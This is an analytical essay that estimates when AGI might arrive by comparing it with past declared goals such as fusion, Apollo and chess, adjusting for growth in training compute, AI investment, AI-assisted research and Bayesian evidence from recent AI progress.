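| Model | By 2036, largest run costs $100 million | By 2036, largest run costs $100 billion |
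|---|---|---|
| Five compute doublings equal one research doubling | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson weighted the two spending assumptions about equally, which gives his 15%. Only half of the rise from 4%, the calendar-year figure, comes from counting compute the way he counts researchers. The rest comes from the estimates based on the brain, which he calls highly speculative and which break his own rule against using estimates of how much computation AGI needs.

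Fast growth in research effort can raise the estimated chance of AGI substantially, even from a very sceptical starting point. With a first-trial probability of 1/3000 for calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.5%. If a doubling of compute counted as much as a doubling of researcher-years, and spending reached $100 billion, the chance would be 8%. Epoch AI regards such upward adjustments, along with the choice of reference classes, as the most important part of the method.

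### What happened to training compute

Davidson's assumptions for 2036 imply a training run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending of $100 million is 22 times what GPT-3 cost, and a hundredfold fall in the price of compute raises that to 2,200 times GPT-3's compute. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the five years after GPT-3, training compute grew almost as much as the conservative assumption allowed for in sixteen.

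Training spending rose and the price of compute fell faster than he had assumed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about five times the conservative figure for 2036. A dollar bought roughly sixteen times as much compute for Grok 4 as it had for GPT-3. A steady path to his hundredfold fall in price would have given about four times as much by then. This comparison is rough because the two cost estimates used different methods.

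Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The table extends that rate from Grok 4.

| Assumption for 2036 | Spending on the largest run | Compute | Date at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Autumn 2025 |
| Used in his overall central estimate | $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Early 2027 |
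| Aggressive | $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | About the start of 2030 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although on trend the record should have been several times higher by then. One possible reason is that developers disclose too little about some large models for Epoch to estimate their compute directly, so it infers compute from benchmark scores. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ is therefore best read as a minimum. The other possible reason is that companies have started using their chips for purposes other than ever larger single runs. They are still buying compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year.

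### What that growth was worth

The value of this growth in typical years follows from Davidson's central settings. The arithmetic is new, and uses Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

1. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is 10.7 doublings.
2. Five doublings of compute equal one doubling of researcher-years, so 10.7 doublings equal 2.14.
3. A field growing at 4.3% a year doubles its total effort in 16.5 years, and 2.14 × 16.5 is about 35 years.

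Five years of AI development therefore contained as many trials as 35 years in a typical field. To find what another tenfold rise would add, a forecaster also needs to know the number of earlier failures.

1. From a dollar's worth in 1956 to GPT-3, compute grew by 58.7 doublings, which is 193 typical years. Adding the 35 years since gives 228.
2. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, or 10.9 typical years.
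3. With *N* = 300, the chance that it produces AGI is 10.9/(300 + 228 + 10.9 − 1), or 2.0%.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold rise takes about seventeen months, so the yearly chance of AGI is around 1.4%. That is five times the 0.27% estimate based on calendar years, but still below the 2% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply. The result depends on how much research a given increase in compute is worth. If one doubling of compute were worth a doubling of researcher-years, the next tenfold rise in compute would have a 3.7% chance of producing AGI. If it took ten doublings of compute to match one doubling of researcher-years, the chance would be 1.3%.

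The even spread gives a higher figure. It assigns 4% to each of the twenty tenfold steps between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Grok 4 is 5.7 steps up, so the failure to reach AGI so far has eliminated 5.7 × 4%, or 23%, of the probability. The chance of reaching AGI in the next step is therefore 4% divided by the remaining 77%, or 5.2%. By the same method, the lifetime model gives about 2.5% and the evolution model about 3.7%. The average of all four is 3.4%.

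Under the four models, the chance of AGI arriving between GPT-3 and Grok 4 was 7% to 14%. That it didn't arrive is mild evidence that AGI needs more compute than the models assume, and the last calculations already include that evidence. If the largest run grows to the aggressive projection of 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2036, the average chance of AGI by then is about 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI a roughly 20% chance of arriving before 2039, and Metaculus forecasters gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2030. Counting compute instead of years brings the estimate from the historical record closer to the experts' forecast, but still leaves it far below the Metaculus forecast.

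These figures all use the largest single training run. Davidson would have preferred the total compute used for AI research, but the largest run was easier to measure. Measuring the total may soon be possible, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Total compute may be growing more slowly than the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If research compute grew at that rate, a calendar year would count as about four typical years instead of nearly eight. Epoch AI also found that about a third of the growth in the largest runs since 2018 came from training for longer, and companies can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely.

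### Fusion as a test

If counting effort is a better method, it should better explain progress toward a goal whose funding did not grow. A fusion programme with a level budget adds the same amount of work each year to an ever larger total. A 1% rise in total effort takes about five weeks in the programme's tenth year and nine months in its seventy-fifth. On this simplified assumption, the fifty years from 1976 to 2026 contained only 26 typical years of effort, and the next ten will contain three. Ten years of AI research with 11% annual growth would contain 25.

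This helps explain the old joke about fusion. A physicist who has no idea how much work a reactor needs might guess that the remaining work equals the work already done. If funding stays constant, the expected wait then always equals the number of years already spent on research, as in the briefings that Turchi remembered. The predicted date can therefore keep receding even if no one exaggerates.

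American spending rose and fell, so the level budget is only an approximation. The 1976 plan allows a more direct test because it gave its forecast in money as well as years. The whole programme received roughly $7 billion in 1978 prices between 1953 and 2000, less than half of the $15.5 billion that the plan's aggressive path still required in 1978. Measured in effort, the plan's forecast of a demonstration reactor by 1998 therefore remains untested.

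However, a forecast deserves little confidence if it remains unrefuted only because nobody funded the test. Governments did fund the National Ignition Facility, and it still achieved ignition a decade late. Measuring progress by effort also assumes that money can replace time. Davidson notes that his researcher-year trials leave out the benefit of spreading research over time. For example, engineers have to build ITER before anyone can learn from it, and doubling the staff would not halve the construction time.

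AI developers lose less by hurrying, because their experiments are quicker. But some of what they need may take time however much they spend, such as noticing that a popular method has stopped working or training people who think of a different one. To the extent that it does, the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4 amounted to less than 35 years of ordinary research.

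## Does growing investment take AGI out of the class?

Counting effort instead of years raises the forecast for AGI, but it still treats AGI as one technical goal among many. A more radical argument is that no earlier programme had anything like AI's growth in money and computation, so the record of those programmes has no bearing on AGI. The argument depends on four premises.

1. The inputs to AI have grown faster than the inputs to earlier goals.
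2. Progress follows inputs.
3. The growth will last long enough to reach AGI.
4. Investment is independent of results, so it is extra evidence on top of AI's measured progress.

### AI spending beside the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which for these companies increasingly means data centres and the chips inside them. The last column compares this spending, as a share of American GDP, with the 0.4% that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at their peak.

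| Year | Spending by the five companies | Share of US GDP | Multiple of either programme's peak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 2 |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 3 |
| 2026, forecast | $755 billion | 2.4% | 6 |
| 2027, estimate | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 8.5 |

These shares overstate AI effort. The companies spend worldwide, while the GDP figure is American, and in 2022 much of the money went on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Subtracting the whole 2022 amount leaves $600 billion for 2026, or 1.9% of GDP. Many of the chips also serve paying customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving its users. At that rate, a year's spending would be about 0.13% of GDP, a third of Apollo's peak share.

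Spending on earlier projects also rose steeply. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked about four years after the project's tentative approval, and Apollo's reached $3.0 billion in 1966, six years after its first studies. Stine found that spending then fell rapidly in both cases. AI's growth has lasted longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The computing power used for computer chess grew for six decades, but at only 38% a year. AI is therefore exceptional because its growth has been both fast and long-lasting.

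### What growing inputs buy

More computation makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on about 40 benchmarks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested the relationship between a model's training compute and the length of task it can complete, which they mostly inferred from benchmarks. They used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use the same training methods, so better methods can't explain why the larger ones do better. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a given percentage rise in compute went with a roughly constant percentage rise in task length. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within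 the families and benchmarks. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the gains flattened slightly at the top.

However, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that research becomes less productive as effort grows. Keeping Moore's law going, for example, took more than eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines in productivity in agricultural and medical research.

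The two results are compatible. Chips kept improving at a steady rate for decades because the number of researchers kept growing. Wiblin gives an example from AI, where a researcher told him that some of his doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Yet the pace of progress over that decade was roughly constant, because the problems got harder as the tools got better.

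Progress therefore stays steady when inputs grow by a constant percentage, and slows each year when inputs stay level. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. The argument thus depends on inputs continuing to grow, not just on spending staying high. It also assumes that more inputs can supply what is still missing for AGI, which was not true of protein structure prediction until researchers found the right method.

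### How long the growth can last

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that, at current growth rates, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. It concludes that present efforts to expand supply can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so energy is unlikely to stop the growth this decade.

**Chips.** The same review cites an estimate that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Continuing the present trend would require only 10,000 times. Wiblin cautions that the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The price of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but the cost of renting a widely used 2022 chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

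Companies can't keep doubling their AI spending for long. If it doubled twice more from Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, it would reach nearly 14% of GDP in 2029, about twice the peak of the American housing boom. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, August 2026) reported a consensus forecast of roughly 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate is already above that. But if the consensus is right about the later years, spending growth, the fastest source of growth in compute, will run out before power or chips do.

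Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which most better training methods got more out of the same data, and an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most of the apparent progress in methods is really progress in data. If Millidge is right, a shortage of good data would also slow progress in methods. Local opposition to data centres has been a nuisance so far but not a limit. It had cancelled $85 billion worth of American data centres in three years, about a ninth of what the five companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

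Whitfill and colleagues calculated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would then complete month-long programming tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Both dates are probably too late, since they extend a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, but Wiblin reports that it has recently doubled every four months. Slower compute growth would still delay progress if compute is the bottleneck.

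### By about 2030, or much later

These limits are the basis for a common view about when AGI will arrive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "this decade or bust" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a similar case in 2025. Both argue that AI is now going through many tenfold increases in compute and efficiency within a few years. Companies have moved from small budgets to enormous ones and from general-purpose chips to specialised ones, and they can make each change only once. On this view, if the surge doesn't produce AGI, or AI that can greatly speed up research, by about 2030, growth will slow and the yearly chance of AGI will drop.

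To see how the drop works, suppose each tenfold rise in training compute has the same chance of producing AGI. The table uses a chance of 5%, which is close to the even-spread estimate in the previous section, and a more optimistic 20%. The slowest growth rate is for the case where budgets stop rising and compute gets 30% cheaper each year.

| Growth in compute per year | Time for a tenfold rise | Yearly chance of AGI at 5% per tenfold rise | Yearly chance at 20% |
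|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 3.5% | 14% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| 1.4-fold | 6.5 years | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The yearly chance falls by more than three-quarters when growth slows from the top row's rate to the bottom row's. But the calculation does not make AGI likely by 2030. Four years of fivefold yearly growth from the start of 2027 would give a 13% chance at 5% per tenfold rise, and a 46% chance at 20%. A forecaster can accept the argument for a slowdown, which is based on budgets and factories, and reject the argument that AGI will arrive first, which depends on a judgement about how close AI already is to AGI. Her median date then moves far beyond 2030.

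The philosopher Toby Ord expects the slowdown sooner, saying in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027. He has argued that much recent progress came from sources that started small and so were cheap to expand. One is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of training costs, making it ten times larger raises the total by 9%. Once it accounts for half, a further tenfold expansion multiplies the total by 5.5. Another source is letting a model work longer on each question, which raises the cost of every answer.

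Wiblin offers three replies. The first is a finding he lists among the main evidence of 2026, that longer working time for models mattered less than people had believed, so recent gains depended less on costlier answers. The second is that the Epoch index was still rising at its faster, post-2024 pace in mid-2026. The third is that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as its predecessors, made a sudden jump in capability, and he expects companies to repeat such jumps every year or two as they obtain more chips. These are good reasons to doubt that a slowdown had begun by 2026, but they are weaker evidence about 2028, when each such jump will cost several times more than the last.

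### Investment that follows results

AI companies' spending depends on how well their models perform. Sales rose sharply when coding agents became reliable enough to use around the end of 2025, and Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026. Revenue attracts investors, who pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories still rely mainly on outside investment, so their budgets depend on what investors expect.

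A forecaster who adjusts for growing investment risks counting the same news twice. Suppose she brings her date for AGI forward because a new model does well on long programming tasks. A month later the company raises $30 billion because of that model, and she brings her date forward again. The second revision is justified only to the extent that the money will buy progress she had not already expected.

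Investment could still be useful evidence if companies knew something outsiders did not. Wachter and Wachter reason that companies would not risk bankruptcy by spending so much unless they expected profits to match. They calculate that the planned spending makes sense if AI raises productivity in its own sector about 2.7-fold, which alone would add about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. Their more dramatic scenarios, which add as much as 58 points, require further productivity booms that may not happen. Today's spending therefore implies that companies expect AI to be very profitable, but not that they expect AGI.

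Companies can also be wrong together. Slok points out that American investment in telecommunications peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed. AI spending could collapse too after a year or two of disappointing models, even if AGI remained achievable. Because AI depends on private investors, it may have even less protection from budget cuts than fusion had. Spending growth is most likely to end early if progress is already slow.

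### AI as a research worker

AI now does some of the research on AI, an input that had no real counterpart in Apollo or the genome project. AI companies publish their own figures on this, some of them in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The table draws on accounts by Cunningham and colleagues and by Wiblin, and on an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes.

| Company | Reported figure | Reason for caution |
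|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more research |
| Anthropic | Staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive | METR's survey of technical workers found 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview proposed a better research direction than staff in 64% of cases | These were cases where staff had gone wrong; in cases where they had chosen well, AI did better 20% of the time |
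| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months | This measures use, not results |
| OpenAI | The median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August | This also measures use |

Self-reports can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily in their research, yet Wiblin finds that the company's progress returned to its earlier pace over the next two months. Two months is a short test, though, and METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which suggests a larger effect by November.

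Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up even if the companies add no more people or chips. Their calculation has three steps.

1. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A 1% gain in this efficiency raises the Epoch index by about 0.065 points.
2. Each extra index point raises effective research effort by some percentage, *x*.
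3. Research effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency.

A 1% gain in efficiency therefore leads to a further gain of 0.065*x*%. The process sustains itself if that further gain is at least 1%, which requires *x* to be at least about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *x* at about 9 by taking Anthropic's fourfold figure at face value and spreading it over the 16 index points between its models of February 2025 and mid-2026. A 1% gain then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to about 0.35%, and the gains eventually total about 2.4%. On these numbers, AI more than doubles the effect of any improvement that people make, but the acceleration does not sustain itself.

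Small changes to the inputs reverse that result. METR's survey figures give an *x* of only 2 to 4, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency now improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the third step, with research effort still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7, so a fourfold productivity gain would already be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They also think *x* is rising.

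A self-sustaining acceleration might stop short of AGI for three reasons. One is that AI may use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model. A series of 82 improvements has made that training 33 times faster, and the six models started from a March 2026 version that was already highly optimised. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions, while people needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1% improvement.

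Chips are another constraint. A company with unlimited AI researchers would still need chips to run their experiments, and by one estimate experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Some better methods also work well only in very large training runs, so they would help little unless compute grew too.

The third reason bears most directly on the definition of AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up on work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than on everything else. Training efficiency could then improve very fast while AI remained a poor manager or teacher. They add that a system good at narrow optimisation might discover a general method, such as a way to keep learning after training, that could then give it the other abilities.

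### A different clock or a different class

Fast-growing inputs do not by themselves take AGI out of the class of declared goals, because membership doesn't depend on budget size. Genome sequencing and computer chess are in the class, and their inputs also grew exponentially. Growth does change how much each year of research counts, and a year of AI research in the 2030s may count for much less than one in 2026.

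A self-sustaining acceleration would also take AGI out of the class, because no earlier goal in the record supplied its own researchers. Progress toward some earlier goals did make further progress easier, as when engineers used computers to design better computers. But this was never enough to offset the growing difficulty that Bloom and his colleagues measured, and progress needed ever more people.

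A forecaster can allow for this possibility by giving it a weight. Suppose AGI has an illustrative 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if AI progress greatly accelerates, and the 13% calculated above if it doesn't. In a 2025 METR study, superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Using those as weights gives AGI a 17% or 23% chance by the end of 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor. That is a different event from the one in the METR study, but using his 60% as the weight gives AGI a 41% chance. Nearly nine-tenths of that 41% comes from the acceleration case, for which past goals provide no base rate.

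## Does AGI belong among these goals?

A self-sustaining acceleration would mean AGI no longer belongs among declared goals, but nobody has shown that one has begun. Until someone does, whether AGI belongs depends on whether it meets the five conditions for a declared goal.

AGI meets the first criterion, a public statement made in advance, as well as any goal in the record. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for a "2 month, 10 man study" of how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. Two of their seven topics, neural networks and self-improvement, are central to AI today. Like a project estimate, the proposal includes a scope, a staff and a schedule, which long-range forecasters seldom provide. In *AI prediction case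 study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore classify it as a plan rather than a forecast of a date.

AGI qualifies as one of these goals about as well as the War on Cancer does, and less well than Apollo. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now spend billions and name AGI as their aim, though the money came much later than the goal. Competition among several rivals doesn't rule AGI out, since the same is true of quantum computing. The start date is disputed, and the weakest point is the test of success, because proposed tests for AGI disagree about what would count. But "a cure for cancer" has the same problem and still belongs in the class.

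### AI's own dated goals

AI researchers have set dates for their own goals before, and those dates are more relevant to this question than anything in the history of rocketry or heart medicine.

| Set in | Goal | Due | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Dartmouth: a significant advance on at least one problem of machine intelligence | 1956 | No breakthrough |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer as world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
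| 1960 | Simon: machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Unreached |
| 1982 | Japan's Fifth Generation: fast reasoning computers with humanlike intelligence | 1992 | Speed reached, intelligence not |
| 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The Dartmouth proposal promised "a significant advance" on "one or more" problems, though people often remember it as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. The actual goal was loose enough that a generous judge might say it was met. But McCarthy, one of the organisers, says in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written fifty years later, that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI was not realised. The Rockefeller Foundation had given half the money requested, about $7,000 according to Hertog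 in Dartmouth's alumni magazine. McCarthy thought the bigger reason was that the participants came at different times and kept to their own research. The best result on show was a program that proved theorems in logic, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had brought with them.

The following year Simon and Newell made their chess prediction, one of four for the next decade. The other three were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) revisits all four.

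Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the original sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The slope is about 0.97 with either date. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services and rough physical work. This is a weaker defense of Simon than it seems, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do all of them, and his claim about the technology covered all jobs.

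The mathematician I. J. Good's predicted dates slipped faster. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994, so his predicted date had slipped about sixteen years in eight years.

There were fewer of these failures than is commonly thought. Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within twenty years, but 42% correctly expected them to take more than fifty. The complaint that AI researchers always promise human-level machines in twenty years is therefore based largely on predictions by a few prominent people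 in one generation.

Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project, which cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). One of the project's leaders said that the machines' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*).

Whether the Fifth Generation project succeeded depends on which of its promises is judged. Its machines reached 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range, but *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) reports that the applications never got beyond demonstrations and that computer makers lost interest. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro thought the project had met its technological goals without proving that its approach was better than the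 alternatives. He had hoped for commercial products by then (Shapiro, 1992). The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, spoke of criticism "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals" in a New York Times report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

OpenAI's recent goals are narrower. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four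 to eight hours. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and announced the result, so the success is weaker evidence than a Moon landing that the public could watch.

Still, OpenAI says it met this goal by the date it set, and none of the older AI goals has a comparable success. The difference is mostly in how far ahead the goals were set. OpenAI set its target eleven months ahead, with a prototype of sorts already running, while Simon was looking twenty years ahead when programs could prove theorems in elementary logic. The goal for March 2028 was 29 months away when Altman set it. If OpenAI meets it, and outsiders can confirm that, AI's own record will look much better than it does now.

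### Reference class tennis

A sceptic compares AGI to fusion, and an optimist answers with chess. The sceptic then brings up the artificial heart, and the optimist brings up the human genome. This is reference class tennis, a phrase that Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses in passing about analogies between AI and fast-breeding animals. The objection to such comparisons is that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a forecaster can get whatever date she likes by picking the class that gives it.

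AI's founders may have misjudged what kind of problem intelligence was. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that the Dartmouth organisers had long experience of getting results by building simple models of complicated problems, and assumed the same approach would work for intelligence. It does work for some complicated problems, but it didn't for intelligence. The three add that people who forecast this way rarely justify grouping their examples together beyond saying that they seem similar.

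The five conditions help by fixing a rule in advance, though two people could apply the same rule and still draw up different lists. Keeping several reference classes and using AI's own history to adjust the weight on each also helps. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to two first-trial probabilities, 1/300 (Davidson's central estimate) and 1/34 (which fits the fourteen declared goals). Seventy years without AGI had an 81% chance under the first and a 32% chance under the second, so by the end of 2026 her weights should be about 72% and 28%. The two classes then give AGI a 2.6% and an 8.8% chance of arriving by 2036, for a weighted average of 4.4%.

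The choice of reference class also matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to Laplace's 1/2 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 1% to 12%. That is a wide range for a planner, but all of it is far below 50%. Getting near 50% requires comparing AGI with goals whose inputs were growing fast, such as chess. The argument is then over how much computation AGI needs, which is at least a question about AI itself.

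### A level on a scale

AI systems improve by degrees, and AGI is a threshold that people have chosen along the way, whereas the atomic bomb either worked or didn't. On this view, reaching AGI is not a distinct event, so it is a mistake to predict its timing from how long such events usually take.

But some goals in the record are also thresholds on a scale. The thousand-dollar genome was a point on a falling price curve, and halving the cancer death rate is a point on a mortality curve. Both can be dated once someone fixes the threshold, but they are best forecast differently from the other goals. In 2015, the price curve was better evidence of when the thousand-dollar genome would arrive than the number of years it had failed to appear.

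Forecasters can see progress toward AGI but not the threshold for reaching it, and changing the threshold changes the forecast date. Even different wordings of a single definition shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues. The objection is a good reason to forecast particular abilities, but it doesn't justify ignoring past goals, because the rule of succession was designed for cases where the threshold is unknown.

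### The brain as an existence proof

General intelligence already exists in the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses less power than most incandescent light bulbs. Alchemists had no similar evidence that other metals could be turned into gold, so AGI seems more likely to be achievable than a goal that might violate a law of nature.

This is true, but it barely changes the expected date. Researchers already knew from the Sun that fusion was possible, and every surgeon had seen a working heart. In Davidson's model, going from a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible to certainty that it is possible raises the chance of AGI by 2036 by only about half a percentage point.

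The brain argument has become stronger in a different way, because two obstacles have shrunk since 1961. That year Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, granted that a computer could in principle imitate the brain if the brain is a machine. But in remarks that Muehlhauser quotes, he added that the imitation might be very slow, and that programmers would first have to describe the brain exactly, which they couldn't. Computers are now vastly faster, and developers no longer need the description because a neural network adjusts its own connections as it trains. Shannon also guessed that a machine good at recognising patterns would have parts with no simple function of their own, and researchers have found this to be true of neural networks. Progress on the two obstacles is a better reason to expect AGI than the existence of brains alone.

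### How strong the direct evidence has to be

Many people who expect AGI soon think the progress they see in AI should outweigh any inference from rockets and reactors. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate how strong their evidence must be to outweigh the record of past goals.

Call AGI "near" if it arrives by the end of 2036 and "far" if it arrives later or never. Then

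odds of near after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if near / chance of the evidence if far)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of near starts at 2.6%, or odds of 10 to 369. Raising it to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, takes a ratio of 369/10, or about 37. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance starts at 5.6% and the ratio needed is about 17.

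Suppose that AGI is near in 26 of a thousand possible futures and far off in the other 974. Suppose also that 80% of the near ones, about 21, would have produced an AI record like that of 2026. The two groups are then equally large among the futures that fit the record only if about 21 of the far ones, or roughly one in 46, would have produced it too.

The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for several likelihood ratios. The last column starts from 10%, which is roughly the chance you get by counting training compute instead of years and assuming that spending grows rapidly.

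| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 5.6% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 10 | 21% | 37% | 53% |
| 17 | 32% | 50% | 65% |
| 37 | 50% | 69% | 80% |
| 100 | 73% | 86% | 92% |

The same arithmetic works backwards on published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving before 2039. Someone who started from 1/300 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to agree with them, and a ratio of about 90 to agree with Metaculus's even odds by late 2030. The comparison is loose because the two groups define AGI differently, but it shows how much they disagree about the strength of the evidence.

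### Is the record of 2026 that strong?

The case that AGI belongs among these goals starts with the breadth of current systems. Dartmouth's list of hard problems was language, abstraction, problem-solving and self-improvement, and a single kind of system now does the first three well and helps with the fourth. Someone who in 2016 thought AGI was centuries off would hardly have predicted this. Suppose she had given it a 2% chance if AGI was far off and an 80% chance if AGI was near. Seeing it happen should then multiply her odds that AGI is near by 40, which is enough to make her take a near date seriously. Todd found that people who expected slow progress have also done worst at predicting the past few years. The latest evidence covers the speed of progress as well as the skill of the systems, and includes METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical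 rate.

However, much of the evidence overlaps. Five findings that each have a ratio of 2 multiply to 32 if they are independent. Higher scores in programming, mathematics and puzzles are not independent, since they largely reflect the fact that models trained with more computation and better methods improve at most things. Five such findings might together have a ratio of 4. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates, and consider this agreement a stronger signal than any one of them. But the agreement has the same weakness, because the people behind those methods were all watching the same systems.

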